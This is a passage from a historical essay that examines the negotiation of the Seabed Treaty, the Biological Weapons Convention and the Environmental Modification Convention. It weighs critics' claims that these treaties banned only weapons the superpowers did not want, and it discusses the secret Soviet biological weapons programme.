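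In April, Keeny and Halperin had predicted that if the United States began with a ban on fixed weapons, it would almost certainly end up also banning systems that moved along the seabed, in exchange for a Soviet agreement to drop the ban on other military activities. That is close to what happened. On 19 August the Soviet Union proposed a new text that covered only weapons of mass destruction, left out the word "fixed" and kept the 12-mile zone. According to *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), the Soviet delegate made the narrower ban conditional on American acceptance of the 12-mile zone.

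Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, called this a substantial move in the American direction. He urged a quick reply because the Soviet Union might otherwise return to proposing demilitarisation, which had given it a strong propaganda advantage. The preamble of the new Soviet text still included a promise to continue negotiating about the remaining military uses of the seabed. Smith advised accepting some such reference because Moscow needed a "face-saver".

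He also urged haste for a reason unrelated to the seabed, which was that the Geneva committee needed evidence of success. Without it, Smith wrote, the "impatient and excluded majority" at the United Nations might challenge a body with limited membership under American and Soviet control. The treaty was partly a way for the two co-chairs to protect their control of the committee.

The dispute over distance was really about navigation. The United States recognised only three miles of territorial sea. It was prepared to accept 12, but wanted a guaranteed right of passage through straits in return, because the wider limit would enclose more than a hundred of them. The Pentagon feared that using 12 miles in an arms treaty would concede that limit without securing the right of passage. In public, Fisher instead defended the three-mile line by saying that it would add roughly two million square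 miles to the ban, in waters close to shore where governments would be most tempted to put weapons.

Fisher's argument was good, and Washington gave up the three-mile line in September. The joint draft of 7 October 1969 therefore followed the American proposal on what to ban and the Soviet proposal on where to ban it, the narrower option in each case. The only important change that made it broader than the American draft was the removal of the word "fixed".

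### What the treaty forbids and leaves out

Article I bars the parties from placing nuclear weapons or any other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. It also bars them from placing launchers, structures or other facilities there that are specifically designed to store, test or use such weapons.

The rule about facilities deliberately goes further than the Outer Space Treaty by covering empty launchers. The study that Smith forwarded in March 1969 discussed whether to ban weapons alone or launchers as well. It said one advantage of the wider ban was avoiding political problems like those that followed the Soviet fractional orbital weapon. Another advantage was that observers could recognise a launcher without having to prove it contained a warhead.

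James Leonard, the American co-chairman, explained the exceptions when he presented the joint draft. He said that the parties should treat submarines like any other ships, and that a submarine anchored to the seabed or resting on it would not violate the treaty (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting*, 1969). A missile submarine can therefore lie on the ocean floor with its nuclear weapons aboard. The ban also does not cover conventional mines and other conventional weapons, microphones and other sensors, or peaceful nuclear explosions. A launcher designed for nuclear weapons is banned even if it can also fire conventional ones.

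It was less clear whether the draft covered vehicles that crawl along the seabed. Lord Chalfont of Britain asked the co-chairs about these "creepy-crawlies", and Brazil wanted the same clarification. The State Department had already prepared an answer for its diplomats to give only if asked, which was that the exception for submarines did not extend to vehicles that could move only while touching the seabed.

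A coastal state may put nuclear weapons on its own seabed inside the 12-mile zone. Other countries may do so only beneath its territorial waters, where it can give an ally permission. In May 1969, the State Department told American diplomats that its own draft left this option open for the alliance, and that they could confirm this if asked.

### The demands of the other delegations

The joint draft disappointed most of the committee. Sweden's delegate, Axel Edelstam, who served under Myrdal, reminded his colleagues in October 1969 that the vast majority of delegations had preferred complete demilitarisation. India had wanted to ban all weapons, bases and fortifications that could threaten a coastal state. Edelstam said that Sweden would still support the text, because any agreement between the main powers that limited the nuclear arms race was worth having.

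He then made the permission claim in almost exactly the form that critics later used, warning that a partial treaty "might be interpreted as legitimizing" whatever it did not explicitly forbid. Sweden therefore proposed putting a duty to continue negotiations in an article of the treaty, where it would bind the parties, and not just in the preamble. Its proposal referred to a more comprehensive ban on the military use of the seabed. Edelstam did not want the weaker phrase "arms race", because governments often used it to mean only additional weapons, or even only new types.

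Other delegates were blunter. Brazil's Sérgio Frazão said many people wondered whether the treaty was part of a pattern of purely bilateral bargaining, which would explain why the draft paid so little attention to smaller states. He thought it did very little for disarmament and exposed those states to new risks. The following February, Morocco's delegate said the committee now seemed to be discussing where to put the arms instead of how to stop the arms race.

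His remark had a real basis. The first joint draft simply exempted the 12-mile zone from the ban, but many countries, including the Netherlands, claimed a narrower territorial sea, often of three miles. Poland and the Netherlands pointed out that a foreign power might therefore claim a right to put nuclear weapons between three and 12 miles from their shores, and the drafters corrected the text.

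Verification took up more of the debate than any other subject. Canada's George Ignatieff complained that the "right to verify" was open to several interpretations, some not very reassuring. He proposed a series of steps from observation through consultation and inspection to the Security Council. India's delegate asked how anybody could exercise the right if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or let anyone in. Leonard had argued at the previous meeting that a militarily useful installation would need so much equipment and support at sea that other maritime countries would notice it being built.

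The General Assembly sent the text back to Geneva at the end of 1969. The co-chairs submitted a revised version on 23 April 1970. The State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970) describes it as incorporating, with few modifications, amendments from Argentina, Canada and Mexico. The co-chairs made further changes before the Assembly voted that December. The table shows what happened to the main demands.

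| Demand | Supporters included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all weapons or all military uses | India, Sweden, Bulgaria, Hungary | Refused |
| Extend the ban to the seabed under territorial waters | Japan | Refused |
| Stop other states from using the gap between narrow territorial waters and the 12-mile line | Netherlands, Poland | Accepted |
| Give coastal states notice of investigations near them and a part in resolving doubts | Canada, Nigeria | Accepted in part |
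| Guarantee entry to a suspicious installation as a last resort | Canada | Refused; the parties can agree on an inspection |
| Refer an unresolved complaint to the Security Council | Canada, Netherlands, Czechoslovakia | Accepted |
| Allow verification through international procedures | Canada, Italy, Japan | Left out in April 1970, accepted in the final text |
| Put a duty to continue negotiating in an article of the treaty | Sweden, India, Poland | Refused in April 1970, then accepted as Article V |

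The smaller states got most of what they asked for on procedure and their coastal rights, but nothing on the range of weapons. One would expect this if the two powers had settled the main question, which weapons to ban, between themselves and were willing to concede the rest. The concessions still had some value. *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, confirms that a party may verify by its own means or with another party's help, which matters to a country without deep-sea equipment.

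Article V was a mixed result for Sweden. Soviet allies had supported Sweden's amendment, but Leonard told the committee in April 1970 that the preamble went far enough. The United States later gave way, so the final treaty contains a binding promise to negotiate in good faith. However, the promise concerns further measures to prevent an "arms race" on the seabed, a phrase Edelstam had advised against.

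### The vote in the General Assembly

By October 1970 the superpowers were collecting co-sponsors for a resolution supporting the treaty. The U.S. *Telegram 2766 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1970) reports that all their allies in the Geneva committee had agreed to sign, along with Sweden, Argentina, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Morocco and Nigeria. Egypt agreed on condition that the superpowers repeat an assurance that it could take a complaint straight to the Security Council, because it did not want to have to consult Israel first under the treaty.

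An Indian expert thought the resolution should also call for more negotiations about the seabed. Edelstam told the Americans that Sweden would not raise the matter, and agreed to try to talk his Indian colleague out of it. Sweden had been the main advocate of a commitment to further negotiations a year earlier. The treaty now included the article it wanted, so it had less reason to risk the agreement over a resolution. Still, the episode shows that a leading critic was willing to lobby a colleague to help the final text along.

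Mexico was more reserved. The Soviet delegation had conditional permission from Moscow to accept a change that García Robles wanted in the resolution's preamble, but Mexico's co-sponsorship still depended on agreed statements about what the telegram calls its "substantive problems". Brazil would keep its promise to vote in favour but would not sponsor the text.

In December, only El Salvador and Peru voted against the resolution, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American governments claimed territorial seas of 200 miles, but the treaty let other countries investigate seabed activities starting 12 miles from shore. Its disclaimer that no provision affects any country's maritime claims evidently did not satisfy them. Smith's study had predicted in March 1969 that some states, to protect their claims, would oppose any boundary. The three governments' votes provide little evidence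 about whether the treaty was empty. France's abstention is harder to interpret because France had suggested a wider ban, but had also refused to take its seat in the Geneva committee and generally kept away from treaties the superpowers had drafted there.

None of the four ever joined the treaty. Some governments that voted for it in New York were also slow to join. Argentina ratified it in 1983 and Brazil in 1988, and Mexico joined in 1984, more than thirteen years after the vote. These delays are probably a better sign of how much these governments valued the treaty than the 104 votes in favour.

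### Plans for weapons on the ocean floor

There is unusually direct evidence that the ban covered only weapons the United States did not want. *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* (Nitze, 1968) enclosed a memorandum for President Johnson listing what the agencies had and had not agreed about a seabed ban. They agreed that it would not prohibit any weapon in the Pentagon's current or projected plans, that most fixed systems on the seabed would cost more than either submarines or land-based missiles, and that banning such systems was the form of seabed arms control least harmful to national security.

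The Joint Chiefs still objected. They would not accept that the banned weapons could never be useful, and thought a treaty had "a potential for grave harm". In April 1969 they repeated the phrase and argued that, although it was premature to decide whether the United States should put nuclear weapons on the seabed, it might one day need to. They thought a ban would remove a possible American advantage, because the Soviet Union had far more land on which to disperse its missiles, while the United States had better marine technology and easier access to the deep oceans.

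The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, had considered putting large missiles on the ocean floor, either in silos or on crawling vehicles with control cables. The Joint Chiefs specifically asked to keep the option of mobile systems, and the May draft protected it. They lost it when the United States agreed to remove the word "fixed" without asking for an exception for crawlers. Because they had to give up an option they had asked to keep, the strict emptiness claim is false for the United States by the test set out at the start.

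The sacrifice was nevertheless small. Nobody cancelled a programme, and the same study that recorded the military's worries found that such weapons were not worth their cost at the time. It also noted that the United States would still have thousands of square miles of seabed inside its own coastal zone, where it could do research and even deploy weapons if needed. In this respect the seabed ban restricted less than the ban on bombs in orbit, which came close to covering a weapon the Soviet Union was testing.

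The Soviet Union probably gave up even less. American agencies agreed in 1968 that geography made seabed missiles more attractive to the United States, and the Joint Chiefs considered a ban clearly advantageous to Moscow. Soviet submarines and warships could not easily reach the open ocean, so supporting a distant installation on its floor would have been hard. This evidence comes from American judgments rather than Soviet plans, but it is consistent with Moscow's readiness to propose a much wider ban.

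Interest in seabed missiles continued after 1971. In 1980, the Pentagon's survey of possible bases for its new MX missile included a scheme called Orca, which would have anchored missiles in capsules on the ocean floor. The United States never built it, and the treaty would have prohibited it more than 12 miles from the coast. More recently, news reports have described a Russian project called Skif, a missile that would sit on the seabed until it received a signal to launch. Press accounts of a secret weapon are weak evidence, and they don't establish that Russia has deployed one. If the project is real, the Seabed Treaty is similar to the orbital ban, a promise that was easy to make and later became inconvenient.

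The treaty may also have restrained countries with fewer alternatives. The 1969 study suggested that a less advanced power might use crude nuclear devices on the seabed for blackmail in a local conflict, since this required relatively little technology. That use is plausible, even though seabed weapons made no sense for a superpower with submarines. But most such countries were about to renounce nuclear weapons altogether under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government that refused to sign that treaty might well refuse the seabed treaty too.

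### The seabed as an alternative to the test ban

The diversion claim was weak for the Outer Space Treaty but is much stronger for the Seabed Treaty, because American officials discussed diversion as a benefit. One argument the March 1969 study listed for negotiating about the seabed was that the subject would occupy the Geneva committee and "could reduce pressures for premature efforts" on harder questions, such as a complete test ban.

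A companion paper on the test ban was even more candid. The United States had publicly supported a verified ban for more than a decade, and the new Nixon administration was deciding whether to keep doing so. One argument for continuing was that quietly repeating the position would probably not start any negotiations, and officials could "work to focus attention on other arms control issues". If the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted inspection, the technical details would give Washington many chances to control the pace of the talks until it no longer needed to test. The paper listed these arguments as options, alongside counterarguments, and not as orders to the delegation, but they still show that senior officials saw the seabed talks as a way to avoid something more demanding.

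The evidence that the talks delayed a test ban is weaker. The Soviet Union refused inspection on its territory, and the United States wanted underground tests for its missile defences and for missiles with several warheads. Smith (1969), in a second *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, told Henry Kissinger that the seabed was the only item before the Geneva committee that appeared negotiable. On the day that Fisher presented the American seabed draft, Italy's delegate said that verification was still the obstacle to a test ban, although he praised Sweden for submitting a draft treaty and bringing its scientists' work to the committee.

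Sweden's draft also shows that the seabed talks did not silence the critics. The American study had warned that India, Brazil and Sweden would go on demanding a test ban whatever happened on the seabed. On 18 February 1970 Myrdal proposed that the superpowers and the delegations that had submitted working papers should finish the seabed text in an informal group, so that the committee could devote its formal meetings to other subjects until the text was ready. This would have limited the diversion from those subjects, and it suggests that she thought the treaty worth completing but did not want it to occupy the whole committee for another season.

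### Article V and the review conferences

Edelstam feared that people would read the treaty as approval of what it left out, and he said that in his experience a partial treaty did not lead to a comprehensive one.

The negotiating record gives some support to the fear about approval. Leonard's statement that a submarine could rest on the bottom put on record a drafter's view that this military use of the seabed was legal. The treaty also bars parties from interfering with the activities they observe, which gives some protection to military equipment it does not ban. But neither point created much new freedom. Submarines could already use the high seas. The United States had relied on the freedom of the seas to justify its other activities on the bottom in August 1968, before either superpower had tabled a draft, so an American lawyer could have defended the microphones without the treaty.

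Edelstam's other prediction was right. At their first review conference, in Geneva in 1977, the parties noted with satisfaction that nobody had needed the treaty's complaint and verification procedures. This would be expected if every party was complying, but also if nobody wanted to do what the treaty banned. The parties reaffirmed the commitment in Article V and agreed that the 12-mile zone struck the right balance between preventing a nuclear arms race and letting states control verification near their coasts. In 1969 Japan had said that the exemption for territorial waters should be accepted for the time being, and hoped that the treaty would eventually cover them.

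Further conferences followed in 1983 and 1989. Sweden was still proposing text at the third conference, twenty years after it first asked for the duty to negotiate, according to the UN catalogue entry for *Proposal of Sweden for inclusion in the final declaration* (1989). No later treaty has extended the ban to conventional weapons, sensors or the coastal zone.

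## The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a ban one drafter secretly broke

The seabed treaty covered weapons that nobody had built, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature fourteen months later, requires its parties to destroy any biological weapons they own. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, contrasted the superpowers' draft with earlier treaties that had banned things no country had yet done. Yet the draft also looked like one of the best examples of the critics' charge, because the United States had already given up biological weapons on its own and the text left out chemical weapons, which both superpowers held.

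### The American renunciation and the Soviet change of position

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The United States soon also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Myrdal pointed out in Geneva in 1970 that the United States had asked for neither reciprocity nor verification, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament.

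Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union and most of the nonaligned states in Geneva wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, and in 1970 the General Assembly commended a nonaligned memorandum that took this approach. The Soviet Union changed its position on 30 March 1971, when it submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. Guhin told the White House the same day, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, that the Soviet delegate had earlier linked such a move to American ratification of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war.

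American officials were pleased. Kissinger (1971), in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, advised Nixon that it was in the country's interest to bind others to a policy it had already adopted on its own. The treaty would therefore require nothing new of the United States, though Kissinger evidently hoped it would restrict other countries. On 5 August the two sides submitted identical drafts.

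### Objections to the August draft

García Robles gave Mexico's reply on 24 August. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Five Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1971) reports his complaint that the draft eliminated only weapons with "neither military nor practical value". For chemical weapons, which were more dangerous and more often used, it offered "a declaration of good intentions". He noticed that delegates had first heard a separate treaty justified on the grounds that germs were militarily unimportant because they endangered the attacker, and later on the grounds that they might wipe out humanity. He also quoted Myrdal's ironic question about whether governments would ban most chemical weapons only gradually, as each became "militarily insignificant".

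His best argument was that a biological ban was no easier to verify than a chemical one. The usual reason for postponing a chemical ban was that nobody could verify it, yet the superpowers were willing to sign a biological ban without inspection. Mexico therefore proposed an immediate moratorium on the most toxic chemical agents with no civilian use, mainly nerve agents. Experts could revise the list later, and the complaint procedure accepted for biological weapons should be good enough for these agents too.

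Washington had an answer that it would not have wanted to give in public. Kissinger explained in a memorandum that effective inspection would be extraordinarily intrusive for both superpowers and that biological weapons had "questionable utility", so all the agencies considered a complaint procedure adequate for them. This reasoning is consistent, since cheating matters less when the weapon is useless. But it meant conceding García Robles's point about why biological weapons were banned first, and it depended on Moscow sharing the low American opinion of them.

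The critics disagreed about the alternative. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971) recorded a Mexican suggestion that countries could renounce biological weapons unilaterally while they negotiated a treaty on both biological and chemical weapons. Myrdal thought unilateral decisions were no substitute for binding agreements, and the Soviet delegate quoted her approvingly.

Other delegations wanted the ban to cover use. The British draft had forbidden any use of biological weapons, but the joint draft forbade only developing, making and keeping them. Many parties to the Geneva Protocol had reserved a right to retaliate in kind. Japan and Morocco worried that a clause protecting existing obligations under the Protocol might also protect these reservations. Japan added that a country could quickly turn agents held for peaceful purposes into weapons. Mongolia, a Soviet ally, replied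 that a new ban on use would give Western governments a pretext for distorting the Protocol. Mexico didn't press the point, because it considered the use of both kinds of weapon already illegal.

The complaints procedure was probably the weakest part of the draft. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where both drafters had a veto. Japan, the Netherlands and Nigeria wanted impartial investigators to establish the facts before any political body decided what to do. Mongolia objected, saying the Council itself must choose how to investigate.

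### What the other delegations obtained

The August draft already included a duty to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. Eleven nonaligned members, including Sweden, Mexico and India, asked that each party also accept "the principle of complete prohibition of chemical weapons" and seek an early agreement. In the final Article IX, the parties affirm "the recognized objective of effective prohibition" and undertake to continue negotiations with a view to early agreement. The eleven obtained a stated goal and some urgency, but the drafters replaced "complete" with "effective", possibly because Japan had asked for wording that reflected the importance of verification.

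Sweden also widened the ban itself. It had predicted in a working paper that within a decade chemists would be able to make many highly toxic compounds modelled on natural ones. Article I therefore covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a country cannot escape the ban by synthesising a poison instead of extracting it. It also bans any quantity of an agent that has no peaceful justification, which Argentina later cited as a precedent for a ban on environmental warfare with no threshold. Egypt got the words "never in any circumstances" included. At the request of several delegations, the parties also agreed to help a country if the Security Council found that a violation had put it in danger.

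The delegations had less success with checking compliance. The eleven obtained a right to consult through United Nations procedures, but complaints still went to the Security Council. Canada and Morocco had asked that countries report the destruction of their stocks. The treaty doesn't require this, although both superpowers called on parties to do it. Mexico's moratorium failed completely.

Twelve Western and Soviet-bloc delegations submitted the revised text on 28 September, with no nonaligned state as co-sponsor. The nonaligned members presented a separate memorandum on chemical weapons that day. The Assembly commended the convention in December, but Sweden did not sign it until 27 February 1975, almost three years after it opened for signature, according to the Swedish government's *Convention on the prohibition of the development, production and stockpiling of bacteriological* (1972).

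### The secret Soviet programme

At about the time of the Assembly's vote, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places it between 1969 and 1971, with the new work starting in about 1972. The Soviet Union had been developing weapons from natural pathogens since the 1920s, and it now wanted to use genetic engineering to make strains better suited to war. Soviet biologists had their own reasons to encourage this. Their field was behind the West's, and they could bring in the new techniques by presenting them as a military need.

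Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the programme, spread across three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were held in reserve, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them, although the strains in its stockpiles were still not genetically modified.

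Accounts differ on how far the weapons could reach. The Federation of American Scientists describes long-range missile warheads that could carry smallpox. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles and concluded that the bomber-delivered weapons were meant for Europe and China.

An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions abroad. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, later attributed the outbreak to an accident at a military laboratory, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. His team had produced an airborne form of plague that could survive outside the laboratory, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed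 Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

Russia admitted the violation in 1992, when Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and banned it by decree. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* quoted the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, as saying that prohibited activities had continued "from 1946 until March 1992". Russia then agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological facilities, but talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996. In 2014, three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Under President Putin, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive and legal.

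There is little evidence about why Soviet leaders signed a treaty they were planning to break. Their papers from the time remain secret, and most of what is known comes from Biopreparat scientists who had no access to high-level decisions. One possible explanation is that Moscow believed the United States was cheating. After November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the American programme was continuing in secret, and they stopped only in 1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision. But the Central Committee documents he consulted date from 1986 to 1992, so the lack of any mention of it there is weak evidence of what leaders believed fifteen years earlier.

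### Why the ban was not empty

The Soviet programme refutes the charge that this treaty banned only what neither side wanted. The convention required the Soviet Union, one of its two drafters, to give up a weapon it badly wanted. García Robles could not have known in 1971 that the Soviets wanted it, because he had to rely on governments' public statements about biological weapons. Kissinger had access to secret intelligence and still assumed that the weapons were of doubtful use.

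That assumption was one of Washington's reasons for accepting a treaty without inspection. Kruzel's argument about secrecy also helps to explain the choice, but a government that accepts a ban without inspection has to guess how much the other side values the weapon, and the United States guessed wrong. Seeing little value in a weapon is therefore a poor reason to forgo inspection, unless there is good evidence that the other side agrees.

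Stricter negotiators probably could not have prevented the violation. Leitenberg says the superpowers removed on-site verification from the British draft, but according to Kissinger's memorandum, written during the negotiations, neither the British nor the Soviet draft included it. The United States did not want intrusive inspection either, so the realistic alternative in 1972 was probably no treaty, and the Soviet Union could then have built the same weapons legally. Because the convention existed, Western governments could at least demand an end to the violation once they knew about it, and Yeltsin's government could admit that a rule had been broken.

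### The route to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Banning biological weapons separately did little to make chemical weapons look acceptable. Article VIII preserves the Geneva Protocol, and Article IX names a chemical ban as an agreed objective, so a government could hardly cite the convention as permission to keep nerve gas. The United States argued that the Protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides. In a speech that Meselson (1971) sent to a Senate consultant, Myrdal "categorically rejects" such attempts to reduce the Protocol's obligations. But the United States held its view before the superpowers had agreed on their draft, so it did not get the idea from the convention.

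An exception in the treaty is better evidence for the permission claim. Article I allows agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Netherlands and Italy had suggested the word "protective", and both superpowers assured the committee that it gave no basis for circumventing the ban. Russian officials who later called the Soviet programme defensive were using this exception to excuse a violation, but the programme was still unlawful.

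Judging the diversion claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a single treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, more than twenty years after the biological one, and entered into force in April 1997. This delay seems to support the nonaligned states' fear that the superpowers would lose interest in chemical weapons once they had dealt with biological weapons, the easier subject.

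However, the main obstacle already existed in 1971. American officials calculated that making 10,000 tons of nerve agents a year would use only about one per cent of a large economy's phosphorus supply, too little to notice in production figures. Italy replied that the share would be more noticeable in a smaller economy. Canada studied whether instruments outside a country could detect weapons tests, and found that one persistent nerve agent would probably be undetectable more than about 10 kilometres downwind. It concluded that remote sensing was impractical without some access to the country's territory.

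Inspection was still a problem two decades later. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, described how hard it was to decide how far inspectors could go when one country suspected another. A combined treaty would therefore probably have either delayed the biological ban or banned chemical weapons in 1972 without inspection. García Robles proposed something close to the second outcome for the most toxic agents. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological ban, so it is hard to be confident that it would have given up nerve gas under a treaty with only a complaint procedure.

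The biological talks probably did not delay a nuclear test ban either, because the ban was still stalled over inspection. In the same August speech, García Robles told the committee that it had practically exhausted the subject.

Article IX may have helped the chemical weapons negotiations by keeping them on the agenda, and the preamble to the 1993 convention refers to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Seabed Treaty also contain promises to negotiate, but only Article IX has led to the agreement it called for. The superpowers had become more careful about presenting other countries with a finished text. When they resumed private talks on chemical weapons in July 1977, Adrian Fisher proposed listing "agreed key elements" instead of drafting a treaty, so that other states could help develop the text, according to the Office of the Historian.

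The separation may have done more harm to the biological ban. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, report that it still lacks the declarations, visits and inspections that support the chemical ban. In 1994 its parties agreed to negotiate ways to strengthen it, but the United States rejected the resulting draft protocol in July 2001. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Kissinger had made much the same objection to inspection thirty years earlier, before anyone in Washington knew how much the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons.

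## The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention and its damage threshold

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention bans attacks that manipulate the weather or other natural processes only if their effects are large enough. The previous treaty that the superpowers drafted together, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans any quantity of an agent that has no peaceful justification. Mexico voted against only the 1977 convention among the five treaties, and its delegation defended this position with a precise version of the permission claim, based on a single sentence.

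### What Article I forbids

In Article I, each party promises not to use environmental modification techniques against another party for hostile purposes, as "the means of destruction, damage or injury", if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Article II defines these techniques as ones that change the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

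The treaty itself does not define the three adjectives. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament gave their meanings in an understanding attached to its 1976 report:

- "widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres;
- "long-lasting" means lasting for a period of months, or approximately a season;
- "severe" means causing serious or significant harm or disruption to people's lives, to natural or economic resources, or to other assets.

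Environmental effects meet the convention's threshold if they are widespread, long-lasting or severe, so any one of the three is enough. The American delegation pointed out that a similar phrase in the new protocols on the laws of war, also being negotiated in Geneva at the time, used "and" instead of "or". Those protocols require environmental damage to be widespread, long-term and severe all at once, and their negotiators thought of "long-term" in decades, so the environmental convention's threshold is much lower.

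To see how the limits work, suppose one party seeds clouds over another's territory during a war, hoping heavy rain will bog down the enemy's army.

| Limit | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Floodwater damages 150 square kilometres | Floodwater damages 400 square kilometres |
| Duration | The roads are impassable for three weeks | The roads are impassable for three months |
| Severity | Lorries arrive late and farmers replant a few fields | The flood drowns villagers or destroys most of a district's harvest |

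The middle column lists effects that fall below each of the three limits, and the convention forbids any operation that reaches the right-hand column on even one row. Causing a two-day flood in a single valley therefore breaks the treaty if the flood kills many people.

The limits are imprecise. It is unclear whether 250 square kilometres is "on the scale of" several hundred, and two governments could easily disagree about when a disruption becomes significant. The American delegation explained that an area could count as widespread if it suffered the combined damage of many operations, even over months or years, so an attacker could not escape the ban by flooding one small district at a time. The delegates left this explanation out of the agreed understanding, so it appears only in the record of the debate. The Americans also said that the ban covered attacks that could reasonably have been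 expected to exceed the threshold, which would include some that failed.

A second understanding casts doubt on the middle column. It lists phenomena that environmental techniques might cause: earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in a region's ecological balance, and changes in weather patterns (including clouds and precipitation), climate, ocean currents, the ozone layer or the ionosphere. According to the understanding, producing any of these for hostile purposes would cause effects above the threshold, or could reasonably be expected to. If one artificial storm counts as a change in weather patterns, the convention forbids even the small flood. But earlier in the session the American delegation had given rain-making as an example of a technique that might not be expected to have such effects. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a "pattern" has to be larger or last longer than a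 storm.

### Where the threshold came from

Between 1967 and 1972, in an operation similar to the invented example, US aircraft seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. After the press reported the operation, the Senate voted in 1973 for a treaty that would forbid any use of environmental modification as a weapon. But while officials were working out the American position in 1974, the Defense Department favoured a ban limited to larger effects, because it wanted to keep the option of using fog and rain-making for tactical purposes.

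The Soviet Union's original draft of 1974 was much broader and had no damage threshold. It would have forbidden parties to develop, prepare or use means of influencing the environment for military and other purposes "incompatible with the maintenance of international security, human well-being and health". A Mexican delegate read it into the record of the UN General Assembly two years later. The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in Geneva on 21 August 1975 covered only use against other parties, and only above the threshold. The Soviet delegation told the Geneva committee that this restriction came from harmonising the two governments' views. East Germany said it preferred the original Soviet draft, and Poland preferred parts of it, but both supported the joint text.

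The 1974 draft was less categorical and unequivocal than the Mexican delegate said, because a government could have argued that its own military purposes were entirely compatible with international security. The ban on development would also have been very hard to apply because, as Canada pointed out, the same research serves peaceful and military purposes. As with the seabed treaty, the breadth of the first Soviet text is weak evidence of what Moscow was willing to give up, but it shows that the threshold was an American requirement.

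This history supports the emptiness claim more directly than any earlier treaty's does. In 1962 and 1969, the Joint Chiefs had to give up options they had asked to keep, even if those options were worth little. In 1974, the Defense Department asked for an exception, and the drafters wrote it into the first article. The claim therefore appears true for the United States by the test set out at the start.

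The list of phenomena is also open to the charge. West Germany's delegate considered man-made earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in the ozone layer or ocean currents unfeasible, and suggested adding the diversion of rivers, a method armies could actually use. The Soviet delegate disputed the scientific judgment, and the final list does not mention rivers. The United States answered that some of the techniques were only theoretically possible, but that it was important to rule them out before anyone perfected them. This was reasonable, since Myrdal had praised the Outer Space Treaty for acting early in the same way. After fifty years, however, nobody has built an earthquake weapon, so this part of the ban has not yet become useful in the way that the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may have.

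The convention may restrict rain-making more than the Defense Department intended. The operation in Southeast Asia covered a large area for several years. A similar campaign against a party to the treaty would probably exceed the limits on area and duration if it worked as planned. However, the United States had already stopped making rain over Asia, so it had no operation to cancel.

### Mexico's rewording

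Near the end of the 1976 session, the Mexican delegation asked the Geneva committee to delete the words "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The delegation argued that the committee was making law on a completely new subject, so whatever it adopted would set a precedent with incalculable consequences. The committee's report attributes this argument only to the delegation, not to García Robles, who was by then foreign minister.

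To show the danger, Mexico's delegation rewrote Article I as a permission. Each party "shall be entitled to use environmental modification techniques for military or other hostile purposes" against another party, as long as the effects are not widespread, long-lasting or severe. Mexico said this was legally equivalent to the original. Miguel Marín Bosch repeated the argument in the General Assembly on 10 December, with "shall have the right" in place of "shall be entitled". He said Mexico refused to be an accomplice in an attempt to legitimise warlike activities through a supposed disarmament instrument.

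The two versions are not equivalent. The actual Article I forbids each party to carry out attacks above the damage threshold. All that follows about attacks below it is that this article does not forbid them.

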